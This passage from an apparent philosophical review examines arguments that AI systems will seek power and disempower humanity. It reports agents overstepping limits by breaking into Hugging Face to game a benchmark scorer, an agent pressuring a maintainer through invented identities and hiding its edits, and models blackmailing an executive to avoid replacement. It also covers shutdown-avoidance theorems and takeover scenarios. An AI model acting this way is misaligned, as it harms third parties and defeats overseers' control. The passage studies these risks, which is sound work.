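Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, although it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. We therefore need to ask what training actually produces, and the answer may depend on what the agent would do instead of shutting down. Thorstad's case is strongest when the alternatives involve grievous harm to humanity, which training would presumably discourage. If the alternative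 is to continue useful work, developers may have rewarded the agent for that thousands of times.

### Goals that fit the training

Turner has since become much more doubtful about applying his results to real systems. *The Veto Variable* notes that he has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward, which is a reason not to infer their behaviour from how optimal policies behave. He has also said he was very wrong to reject the criticism that it is misguided to think about optimal policies at all. He still believes the theorems reveal something interesting about the utility functions an agent might use internally when it plans.

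In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to bring the theory closer to how agents are trained. They assume that an agent learns a goal of its own, represented as a reward function, and acts optimally for that goal during training. All the goals that meet this condition form the "training-compatible goal set". For example, researchers trained an agent on the game CoinRun, with the coin always at the end of the level. Getting the coin and reaching the end were both goals compatible with this training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

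Now suppose the agent reaches a new state, where it can shut down or go on to other states that it never visited in training. Its training behaviour doesn't constrain the rewards of these states, so we can swap them and still have a compatible goal. If a goal favours shutdown, Krakovna and Kramar swap the reward for shutdown with that of a state to which the agent can keep returning. The agent then prefers to stay on, because it can collect the larger reward repeatedly. If *n* states allow such a swap, the share of compatible goals that favour avoiding shutdown is at least

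*n* / (*n* + 1)

which is 90% when *n* is nine.

Krakovna and Kramar's model makes shutdown less attractive than the two-room example does, because the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once. With γ at 0.9, staying forever in a state with a reward of 1 is worth as much as a single reward of 10, so an agent that could move straight to such a state would shut down only if the reward for shutdown were at least 10. They also assume that rewards are never negative, that the agent gives enough weight to the future, and that it can't return to any state it visited in training.

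The theorems also assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal compatible with its training. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, considers this implausible. He imagines an agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes and then comes across an unattended albino snake. If training placed no constraints on behaviour in new situations, the agent would be at least as likely to steal the snake as to walk away. Real systems learn general concepts such as theft and apply them to cases they haven't met before.

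This is a good reason to reject *n* / (*n* + 1) as an estimate for real systems. But an agent can generalise consistently from the wrong concept, as the CoinRun agent did. An agent that has learned to finish its tasks despite interruptions might treat a shutdown request as another interruption. Krakovna and Kramar's result therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that an agent that behaves perfectly in training may still avoid shutdown later. Thorstad accepts that more training on shutdown requests might improve safety.

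### When someone asks the agent to stop

Thorstad also examines a 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that doesn't involve counting goals. It concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about the results of its actions, not about whether it has interfered with the button. He proves that if the agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it.

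Thorstad replies that the theorem omits the request to shut down. Such a request is evidence that something may go badly wrong if the agent continues, so the agent may come to prefer shutdown. An agent that cares about human preferences also has a reason not to interfere with the button once people have asked it to stop. For example, Thorstad's dog drops things it finds on a walk when told to, even though it would rather eat them.

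Both replies require the agent to care about something that people care about. Thorstad is right that a defender can't just assume the agent won't, but neither reply gives an independent reason to expect that it will.

Developers may also be able to train agents that don't try to prolong their own operation. Thorstad describes an experiment by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, using a reward designed to make them neutral about how long the game lasts. In one example, a game ends after two steps unless the agent reaches a button that adds three more. Ordinary agents often learn to reach the button so they can collect more coins, while a neutral agent does so only half the time. The neutral agents still did nearly as well as possible in the time they had. This is better evidence than Dreamland that developers can remove this tendency to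 prolong operation, but it comes from very simple environments. Thorstad also points out that passing up extra time can make an agent perform much worse.

### Taking resources from a region

An older model comes closer to the conjecture about taking resources from others. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divide the universe into regions. The agent values each region according to that region's final state, and maximises the sum of these values. Its actions can use up or produce resources, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it sends there. The agent is "indifferent" to a region if it values all of that region's possible states equally.

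Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a plan that brings in new resources and eventually replaces any it uses, such as building solar panels that later generate the energy used to make them. They prove that if an agent is indifferent to a region, carrying out a cheap lunch there never makes it worse off, provided that the plan uses only resources the agent doesn't need elsewhere. If the extra resources let it do better in some other region, it strictly prefers to take them. For example, an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips in its factory would cover the surrounding farmland with solar panels if the extra electricity let it make even one more paperclip.

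The model also implies that an agent will trade with others only while it gains more by trading than by taking what they have. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that people may not be safe even if the agent places some value on the region they live in, because it may gain more by using their resources elsewhere. This matches what Thorstad calls rapid swamping.

Here the agent does take things that people depend on. If it succeeded everywhere and permanently, humans would be disempowered, so this version passes the sufficiency test once a premise about success is added. It assumes that the agent is indifferent to people or cares too little about them. Thorstad objected in 2024 that such a claim is about how the agent weighs human welfare against its other goals, and no longer relies on instrumental convergence. That is slightly too strong, since the usefulness of resources explains why an indifferent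 agent would take them. But a defender still has to argue that developers will build such agents and that people would be unable to stop them, because the model supports neither claim.

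## Applying the definitions to recorded AI behaviour

Theorems about power-seeking describe idealised agents, but investigators have also published records of real AI agents going beyond their instructions. To classify such a record, we need to know whether anyone intended the behaviour, and whether it came from the system's objectives or from something else, such as a false belief. We also need to know what kind of power the system sought, whether the behaviour occurred in a staged test or in real use, and how much harm it caused.

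### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an AI agent to turn a known software flaw into a working attack and prove its success by retrieving a secret string called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning.

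The agents' instructions told them to use only one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what they did as misaligned with their assigned tasks, and OpenAI's technical report calls it unintended. METR could read the agents' reasoning and found that many of them acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, and that most of those carried on anyway. This is better evidence than an early account in Fortune (2026), which suggested that the models may not have thought of it as cheating.

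It is harder to say whether the agents' objectives were at fault. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the evaluation's automated scorer worked. Many of their tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. The agents had worked out the flags another way, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so they could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

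This false belief matters because unintended behaviour that results only from a mistake is not misaligned in Carlsmith's sense. The belief explains why the agents kept looking for information after they had the flags, but not why they wanted to fool a scorer. If they had known the truth, they would presumably have cheated by submitting the flags, and would have had much less reason to break into another company's computers.

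The case therefore counts as misaligned power-seeking if faulty objectives need only be part of the cause, which is the more natural reading. OpenAI's review of the main model's training supports the view that they were part of it. During a training run that contributed to this model, agents probed systems outside their tasks more and more often, and were sometimes rewarded for it. Someone who finds the cause too uncertain can use Carlsmith's later notion of going rogue, which does not require faulty objectives.

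The agents gained considerable power over computers. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained administrator-level control of part of its systems and copied four private code repositories. Agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. METR had an AI model tag the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. The model tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 66 as having a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials. The tags overlap, and METR did not check them carefully. The 66 are most relevant to instrumental convergence, because credentials are useful for many tasks.

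Self-preservation, another of the goals on Bostrom's list, fits the record less well. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their task or end their run, so that other agents could learn from the result. Many of these volunteers had little to lose, because they had little time left or believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned that its prospects might already be close to zero, and agreed. These cases count against treating survival as something every agent will pursue. They don't refute Bostrom's thesis, which is that agents protect themselves when doing so serves their goals.

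The agents gained almost no power over people in Dahl's sense of getting someone to do what they would not otherwise do. A few obtained datasets by asking the owners for access. One agent vetoed another's proposal to email a dataset's owner because it would be manipulative, although both were involved in a project that relied on hacking. The agents controlled computers that other people depended on, which is a form of resource control, but Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. The damage OpenAI describes is far below Carlsmith's marker of a trillion dollars.

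Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. The claim that "most agents" attacked is therefore true of that group but false of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a single research model and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the incident provides evidence about two models rather than 700 independent systems.

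### The UK AI Security Institute's test runs

Later the same month, agents took unsanctioned actions during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (about 21%), and the other was among the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3%). A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence.

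In that effort, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The behaviour was "unsanctioned", but AISI had not forbidden it. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them to leave other people alone. The behaviour was still unintended in Carlsmith's sense, because he treats lying to people and harming them as unintended by default, and AISI did not expect the agents to do either.

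As in the Hugging Face case, a false belief may explain part of what happened. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. However, AISI says the agent also went beyond that scope in other runs, even though it had the instructions it needed.

The agent may also have held a more important false belief, that it was in a fictional exercise. AISI cannot yet say how far it believed this, or when it understood that it was acting in the real world. The technical report, as quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), describes the targets as "what were, in practice, real people and organisations". If the agent took the maintainer for a character in the exercise, it resembles a soldier who fires live rounds in a drill because he thinks they are blanks. His mistake is dangerous, but it is no sign that he wants to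 shoot anyone. If the agent knew that the maintainer was real, its behaviour was misaligned.

The agent's concealment doesn't settle the question. When someone publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. If a person did this, it would be strong evidence of bad intentions, but an agent that believed it was playing the attacker in a realistic exercise would have had the same reason to do it.

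The kind of power also differs from the Hugging Face case. The agent tried to change what a particular person did, which Dahl's definition covers, but it failed. Carlsmith's definition of misaligned power-seeking requires only an active effort to gain power, so the failure affects how much power the agent gained but not whether it was seeking any. The OpenAI agents gained extensive access but made little effort to influence people.

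### A staged conflict of goals

Neither incident can show what the agents would have done with different goals. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in a controlled experiment. They gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the instructions gave the model the goal of advancing American industrial competitiveness. The model then read emails revealing that the company was moving away from this goal, and that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair.

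The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the conflict of goals and the planned replacement, none of the models blackmailed anyone. This is better evidence about causes than either incident provides, because the researchers changed the suspected causes and observed the effect.

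The blackmail was unintended in the relevant sense. The researchers wanted to see whether it would occur, but the models' developers had not designed them to do it, and the instructions specified a goal without authorising such means. Even if the models were only pursuing the goal they had been given, that doesn't make the behaviour aligned, just as a sales target wouldn't excuse an employee for threatening a customer.

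A better objection is that the models may have been completing a story. The researchers acknowledge that they placed the crucial facts close together, which may have made blackmail an unusually obvious next step. They also deliberately left the models few other ways to protect the goal. In further runs, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. The gap suggests that it wasn't just acting out whatever plot it was given. But the researchers did not control what the model believed, and a model that says a situation is real may still be acting out a story.

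Successful blackmail would have given the models power over a person, since blackmail works by changing what the victim does. But the executive did not exist, so the models gained no power and did no harm. The high rates describe how the models responded to an input researchers had built to provoke them, and do not show how often a model in use will encounter anything similar.

### Which inputs count

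Carlsmith's practical standard covers any input that a system will actually receive. Taken literally, this includes test inputs, so a laboratory could make a system fail the standard just by testing it thoroughly. That would make the standard useless for premises 3 and 4, which concern systems in deployment, so it is better to count only the inputs a system receives there.

On this reading, the blackmail experiment is not an example of practical PS-misalignment. Strictly, the two incidents aren't either, because both occurred during tests. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was in public use, but the testers had switched off its cybersecurity filters, as AISI did for all the models it tested. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold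 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. A model may therefore fail a standard that the product built from it passes, and Carlsmith's definitions don't specify which of them counts as "the system".

These incidents still differ from the experiment in an important way, because their targets were real companies and people. To cover such cases, an author could replace "deployed systems" in the premise with "systems that can affect people outside the test". This would be reasonable, but the result is a different premise, which the author would have to use throughout the argument.

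It makes sense to count the messages on the message board as inputs under Carlsmith's definition, even though OpenAI did not intend its agents to read one another's messages. The agents read them with the ordinary tools OpenAI had given them, and the messages affected the agents in the same way as any other text.

| Version of the premise | Hugging Face break-in | AISI test runs | Blackmail experiment |
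|---|---|---|---|
| Some AI agents seek access or influence that nobody authorised | Yes | Yes | Yes, within a fictional company |
| Some AI systems engage in misaligned power-seeking on at least one input | Yes, if faulty objectives need only be part of the cause | Unclear: the agent may have thought its targets were fictional | Unclear: the models may have been playing a part |
| Some do so on inputs they receive in deployment | No, but the targets were real | No, but the targets were real | No |
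| Some seek power over humans | Barely | Yes, if the agent knew its targets were real | Only over a fictional person |
| Deployed systems do more than $1 trillion of damage by seeking power | No | No | No |
| AI agents pursue some means so far that success would permanently disempower humanity | No | No | No |

A "yes" in either of the first two rows establishes that row's version, because a claim about "some" systems needs only one example. These versions therefore pass the plausibility test on recorded behaviour alone, without any theorem about random goals. But they fail the sufficiency test, because an agent can break into a company's computers without threatening humanity's control of its own affairs.

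A "no" means only that the case is not an example of that version, not that the version is false. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

The answer in the last row is "no" because of what the agents were trying to achieve, and it would still be "no" if people had not stopped them. If they had succeeded, the OpenAI agents would have learned from Hugging Face how to get passing scores on a benchmark, and AISI's agent would have solved its cybersecurity challenge. The models in the blackmail experiment would have stayed in operation and continued to promote American industry at one company.

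## From AI power to human disempowerment

Even if AI systems seek power and gain far more of it than the agents that broke into Hugging Face, people would not necessarily have less power as a result. Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will acquire substantial power and that their goals will not involve respect for human flourishing. He then works out what else would have to be true for people to lose power, and in what sense they would lose it.

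### Three forms of disempowerment

Domination means having illegitimate power over someone. If AI systems ran a country's banks and forced people to build data centres by threatening to freeze their accounts, the systems would dominate those people. Power over people is not always domination. A basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but if the players have agreed to this and benefit from it, the coach does not disempower them. Bales stays mostly neutral on what makes power illegitimate, though he suggests that it matters whether the holder could use it against the interests of those subject to it.

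Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a good life from day to day, which includes getting food and shelter and forming relationships. AI systems could incapacitate people without giving anyone an order, for instance by diverting so much fresh water to cool their computers that farms failed.

Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. In one of Bales's cases, people keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. People might live well, but they would have no say in most of what happened.

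These cases show that each form can occur without the others. None of the forms is by definition as widespread or permanent as the argument for catastrophe requires. An AI system could dominate one person for a minute, and humanity could lose its influence over civilisation and later regain it. Anyone who predicts human disempowerment should therefore specify its form, how many people it affects and how long it lasts.

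Domination also has a weaker sense, in which having illegitimate power over people is enough, even if the holder never uses it. Bales thinks AI systems in control of armies and economies would plausibly dominate people in this sense. He considers that fairly clear, so he concentrates on whether AI systems would use that power.

### When AI systems would dominate people

A simple argument for disempowerment is that whenever one party gains power, another loses it, so people will lose power if AI systems gain it. Bales replies that this is true of power as domination, but not of power as the ability to achieve things. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and so able to do more, but her patients can do more too. Since instrumental convergence is a claim about the ability to achieve things, the simple argument uses "power" in two different senses. Its defender has to show either that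 AI systems would dominate people, or that they would gain or use their abilities in ways that reduce people's abilities.

AI systems might seek power over people to use their labour, or to stop them from shutting the systems down or building a rival. But a weak system can't gain power over people, and an extremely capable one might not need their labour or be threatened by them. Bales calls the range between these extremes the "Goldilocks zone". If AI improves fairly continuously, its abilities should pass through this zone, unless any system capable enough to control people is already too capable to have either reason to do so.

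The zone probably exists, because a system can be strong in some respects and weak in others. A system that was excellent at hacking but had no robots could threaten people and still need them to run its power stations. But such domination might be temporary. Bales notes that a system might control people while it passed through the zone, then leave them alone once they were neither useful to it nor a threat.

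A system in the zone might also prefer trade to force. War harms even the winner, and people would probably retaliate, using whatever AI systems they still controlled. Bales cites research finding that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many partners can make war more likely, because each country then depends less on any one partner. He infers that trade might do most to prevent conflict if there were only one advanced AI system. However, people would then have no rival AI system to ally with, so force would be less risky for the one system.

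Peaceful trade does not rule out domination either. Critics of the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and China's Belt and Road Initiative argue that lenders can use economic ties to gain power over borrowers, and AI systems might do the same. Whether an AI dominates the people it pays for work depends partly on what makes power illegitimate, which facts about AI cannot settle. On one view, the AI does not dominate them if the work benefits them. On a stricter view it still does, because it uses its power for its own purposes rather than to benefit them.

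### Why the scope of an AI's goals matters

AI systems with power over people might still let people live well. They could pay good wages and remove the threat humans pose to them by restricting access to a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do. Bales thinks the outcome depends heavily on whether the systems have broadly scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales. For a stock-trading AI, making as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, would be a broad goal. Giving advice on one trade within the next minute would be a narrow one.

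A system that tries to achieve a broadly scoped goal as fully as possible has a reason to get as much work out of people as it can. It also has a reason to repress even minor interference, because that interference would slightly reduce what it achieves. People could then lose the ability to build good lives.

AI systems could also incapacitate people by taking resources. A system can sometimes acquire resources without anyone losing, for example by inventing a better mining technique that leaves more metal for everyone. But a system with a broadly scoped goal and the ability to seize nearly everything might take what people need to live. This route doesn't depend on the Goldilocks zone, because an AI could have reason to take people's land and water even if those people were neither useful nor threatening to it.

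Disenfranchisement could follow from either route. AI systems might direct people's decisions, or leave them too few resources to build a civilisation worth having. People could also be disenfranchised while remaining prosperous, as in the Milky Way case. The systems might leave Earth alone because they cared a little about people, or because people had weapons destructive enough to make an attack too risky.

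Systems with narrow goals would usually have no reason to shape civilisation, but Bales allows for exceptions. If taking control were easy enough, a group of such systems might agree to take it together and then promote every member's goals. Many systems might also each take a small amount and together strip people of what they need, as locusts strip a field. Bales leaves such combined effects for other work. This omission is significant for anyone applying his conclusions to Carlsmith's argument, because premise 5 concerns the combined effect of many systems.

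Bales concludes that AI power could lead to human disempowerment in various ways, but that the most radical forms would require extremely strong AI empowerment. He considers the case for disempowerment relatively strong if AI systems are as capable and insatiable as Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine. However, he finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative, and he guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably. His conclusion is less reassuring about milder forms of disempowerment, because an AI would need far less power to dominate the people of one country than to take control of a galaxy.

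### What each version of the premise yields

**Power over outcomes.** An AI with the goal of mapping the ocean floor might become very good at achieving it without anyone losing anything. If its goal conflicted with what people need, or people got in its way, its success could lead to any of the three forms, but a defender must still argue that the disempowerment would be large-scale and permanent.

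**Resource control.** If AI systems illegitimately controlled the world's food, energy and housing, that would be domination in the weaker sense. They would incapacitate people only if they used that control to withhold what people needed. A government that controls the water supply, for example, does not incapacitate people as long as it keeps providing them with water.

**Catastrophic Goal Pursuit**, combined with a premise that the AI succeeds, yields permanent disempowerment by definition, but it doesn't specify what form the disempowerment takes. Thorstad takes Bales to have shown that several forms could fall well short of existential catastrophe, although Bales himself mostly sets aside how bad each would be. Thorstad's definition excludes these milder cases because it covers only existentially catastrophic disempowerment. A defender should say which form the AI's success would bring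 about and why it would be existentially catastrophic.

**High-impact power-seeking.** An AI that left hospitals without electricity for a week, as in the earlier grid example, would temporarily incapacitate some people. Carlsmith's fifth premise has to add the larger scale and the permanence. The power-seeking claim in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) is only that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals. It omits the trillion-dollar threshold, so the next step in that argument has to justify the entire inference from an attempt to gain power to permanent human disempowerment.

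**The conditional version.** Once someone deploys an AI that meets the conditions, the result depends on what kind of power it tries to take. Taking over one company would disempower its managers, whereas taking over the world could bring about all three forms of disempowerment.

| Version of the premise | Disempowerment if the systems succeed | What the argument still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Power over outcomes | None by itself | A conflict with people's needs or choices; success; scale; permanence |
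| Resource control | Domination in the weaker sense, if the control is illegitimate; incapacitation if the systems withhold what people need | Success; scale; permanence |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | Some existentially catastrophic form, which the wording does not specify | Success |
| High-impact power-seeking | None guaranteed; possibly temporary incapacitation of some people | Success in keeping power; scale; permanence |
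| Conditional version | None until an AI meets the conditions; then it depends on the power taken | Deployment of such an AI; success; scale; permanence |

Whether an AI gained its power illegitimately matters only to someone arguing that AI would dominate humans. People who can't get food are incapacitated whether or not the AI acquired the farms lawfully.

### Writing disempowerment into the premise

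Catastrophic Goal Pursuit does best in the table because its wording already contains most of the conclusion. Any of the other versions could do equally well if it were reworded in the same way. For example, "AI systems will seek control over resources" needs further premises about scale and permanence, but it would not need them if it were changed to "AI systems will seek so much control over resources that success would permanently disempower humanity."

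A shopkeeper might argue that thieves will steal from his shop, so it will go bankrupt. This doesn't follow, because most shops survive a few thefts. If he claims instead that thieves will steal enough to bankrupt him, the conclusion follows, but bankruptcy is no more likely than before, and he now needs evidence about how much they will steal. Similarly, a defender who writes disempowerment into the premise no longer has to show separately that power-seeking would go that far, but does have to show that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humans. Thorstad therefore asks for "a correspondingly strong argument" for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

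A defender can also make the test easier to pass by weakening the conclusion. If "human disempowerment" means only that AI systems could control people, then gaining control of enough resources is nearly sufficient for it. But this weaker meaning makes it harder to defend Carlsmith's sixth premise, that the disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, because the systems might never use their power against anyone.

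### Disempowerment without power-seeking

People might also lose power to AI systems that never tried to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people earn that money by working. Governments depend on citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to obey.

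If AI systems did this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that kept relying on people would fall behind those that didn't. People would lose wages and much of their influence as consumers. Governments funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters, much as some oil-funded states do today. Automated police could also make protest less effective.

Each loss could make the others harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a state could replace lost wages with payments to its citizens, but the citizens would then rely on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies that gained from automation could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising to protect automation.

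Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may be rich but have less and less influence over the economy, culture and government. This closely matches disenfranchisement. In absolute disempowerment, people may struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. This is a form of incapacitation.

None of this requires an AI to want power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that disempowerment could happen "without any coordinated power-seeking", and later that it need not involve any deliberate action by AI systems. The second claim is stronger, since many systems might seek power without coordinating. If managers told an AI to lobby for their company, it would be seeking power, but not in the unintended way Carlsmith's premises describe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI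 Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents rather than one.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence may organise against AI long before they lose either. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. Whether resistance would succeed is less clear, and Kulveit and colleagues give reasons it might fail. Timing matters a lot because strikes and votes are most effective while companies and governments still need people.

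Another objection is that human disempowerment might not be bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that it could be a serious mistake not to hand decisions to AI systems that share our aims. Humanity might still be disenfranchised, but it would have chosen this and might benefit. Carlsmith allows for this view. He does not assume that humans should always keep power, and his argument is about disempowerment that AI systems impose on people who have lost control of them.

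The power-seeking premise is therefore not necessary for human disempowerment. Refuting it would remove only one route to that outcome, and a convincing case for the gradual route is not evidence that AI systems will seek power. The remedies differ too. Training every AI to do only what its users intend would prevent misaligned power-seeking, but according to Kulveit and colleagues it would not be enough to stop humans from gradually losing influence.

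The gradual route could still make a takeover easier. Among the claims Bales lists as important to the case for disempowerment is that people will voluntarily hand substantial power to goal-driven systems. If competition leads companies and governments to do this, an AI that later sought more power would already have some of what it needed to take over.

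## What a stricter premise does to the probabilities

Rewording the power-seeking premise changes how likely it is to be true. It also changes how likely disempowerment is if the premise is true, which is easier to overlook. We can work out both effects from the probabilities Carlsmith gave his six premises.

### Carlsmith's estimates

Carlsmith's figures date from April 2021 and concern what will happen by 2070. Each is the probability that a premise is true given that all the earlier ones are.

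| Premise | Probability | What the figure mostly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | His own forecast of AI progress |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Many tasks seem to need planning and strategic awareness, but collections of specialised systems might do them instead |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | Full PS-alignment looks very hard, but practical PS-alignment may not be |
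| 4. Deployed systems seek power in high-impact ways | 65% | Less cautious developers will probably take the risk, but people may respond to smaller failures first |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | A trillion dollars of damage is far from disempowerment, but a world that has let it happen is in serious trouble |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | A view he says he had not thought about very much |

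Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, such as one caused by systems too limited to count as APS systems. He also called the estimate unstable. When he put in low and high figures for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

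In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his total had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises. He repeats "greater than 10%" in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* as the chance that he will live to see AI systems permanently disempower humanity. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he was joining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person there. He also put the chance that frontier AI destroys or disempowers humanity in the double digits, though that estimate covers more than power-seeking.

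These estimates are all Carlsmith's own judgements, and he acknowledges that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it. The calculations below use his 2021 figures because those are broken down by premise, but the reasoning works for any figures.

### Why the total stays the same

Assume that premises 1 to 3 are true. Let *D* be the disempowerment that premise 5 describes and *E* the event that premise 4 predicts. If *D* cannot happen without *E*, then

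P(*D*) = P(*E*) × P(*D* if *E* happens)

With Carlsmith's figures this is 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.26.

Now suppose we replace premise 4 with a stricter one, that deployed systems will seek power to such a degree that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower nearly everyone. Suppose also that we give this premise a probability of 0.35, which is an invented figure. Rewording a premise doesn't make the world any safer, so the probability of *D* is still 0.26. If *D* also requires the stricter event, the probability of the next step must therefore rise to

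0.26 / 0.35 ≈ 0.74

As with the shopkeeper who feared thieves, a stricter claim leaves the outcome exactly as likely as before. The table below compares four wordings.

| What the premise says | Premise | Next step | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some deployed systems seek access or influence that nobody authorised | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Deployed systems seek power in high-impact ways (Carlsmith's premise 4) | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
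| Deployed systems seek power so far that success would permanently disempower nearly everyone | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| AI power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 0.26 | 1 | 0.26 |

The 0.95 in the top row and the 0.35 are both illustrative. We don't yet have a reason to lower our estimate of the danger if a critic persuades us that the strict premise is less likely than premise 4, and we don't have much reason to raise it if a defender persuades us that the weak premise is almost certain.

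The table also shows how much the probability of disempowerment would rise if we learned that a premise is true. Learning only that the weak premise is true would raise it from 0.26 to 0.27, while learning that the strict one is true would raise it to 0.74. An incident like the break-in at Hugging Face is therefore weak evidence of catastrophe if it shows only that AI agents sometimes exceed their authority, and stronger evidence if it also shows how far they would go when more was at stake.

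The product stays the same only if disempowerment requires the event that the premise describes. Suppose someone rewrites premise 4 to say that a single AI system will seek control over all of humanity. Carlsmith's premise 5 also covers cases in which many systems each take a limited amount of power. If those cases account for 0.06 of the 0.26, the new argument yields only 0.20, even though the danger is no smaller. The missing 0.06 should be added separately.

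### The cost of changing the wording halfway

An author equivocates by using the weak premise's probability together with the next step from the strict premise. With the figures in the table, this gives

0.95 × 0.74 ≈ 0.70

when the right answer is 0.26. If we then include the other four premises, the probability of existential catastrophe comes out at about 14% instead of 5%. Each of the two numbers is correct for its own wording, so a reader who checks them separately will find nothing wrong.

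Using the weak premise's probability in place of the strict one's multiplies the right answer by the ratio of the two, which here is 0.95 / 0.35, or about 2.7. The error can be far larger for someone who doubts the strict premise. Suppose she gives the strict premise a probability of 1% and the next step 50%, so that disempowerment has a probability of 0.5%. If she uses the weak premise's 95% instead of the 1%, she gets 47.5%, which is 95 times the right answer.

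Critics can make the opposite mistake. A critic who reads premise 4 strictly might lower its probability to 0.35 but leave the next step at Carlsmith's 0.40. Multiplying the two gives 0.14, about half of what it should be. Critics who think few AI systems will go far enough to threaten humanity could easily make this mistake. Their view is a reason to give the strict premise a low probability, but the probability of the next step should then assume that some systems do go that far.

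### What the reviewers thought

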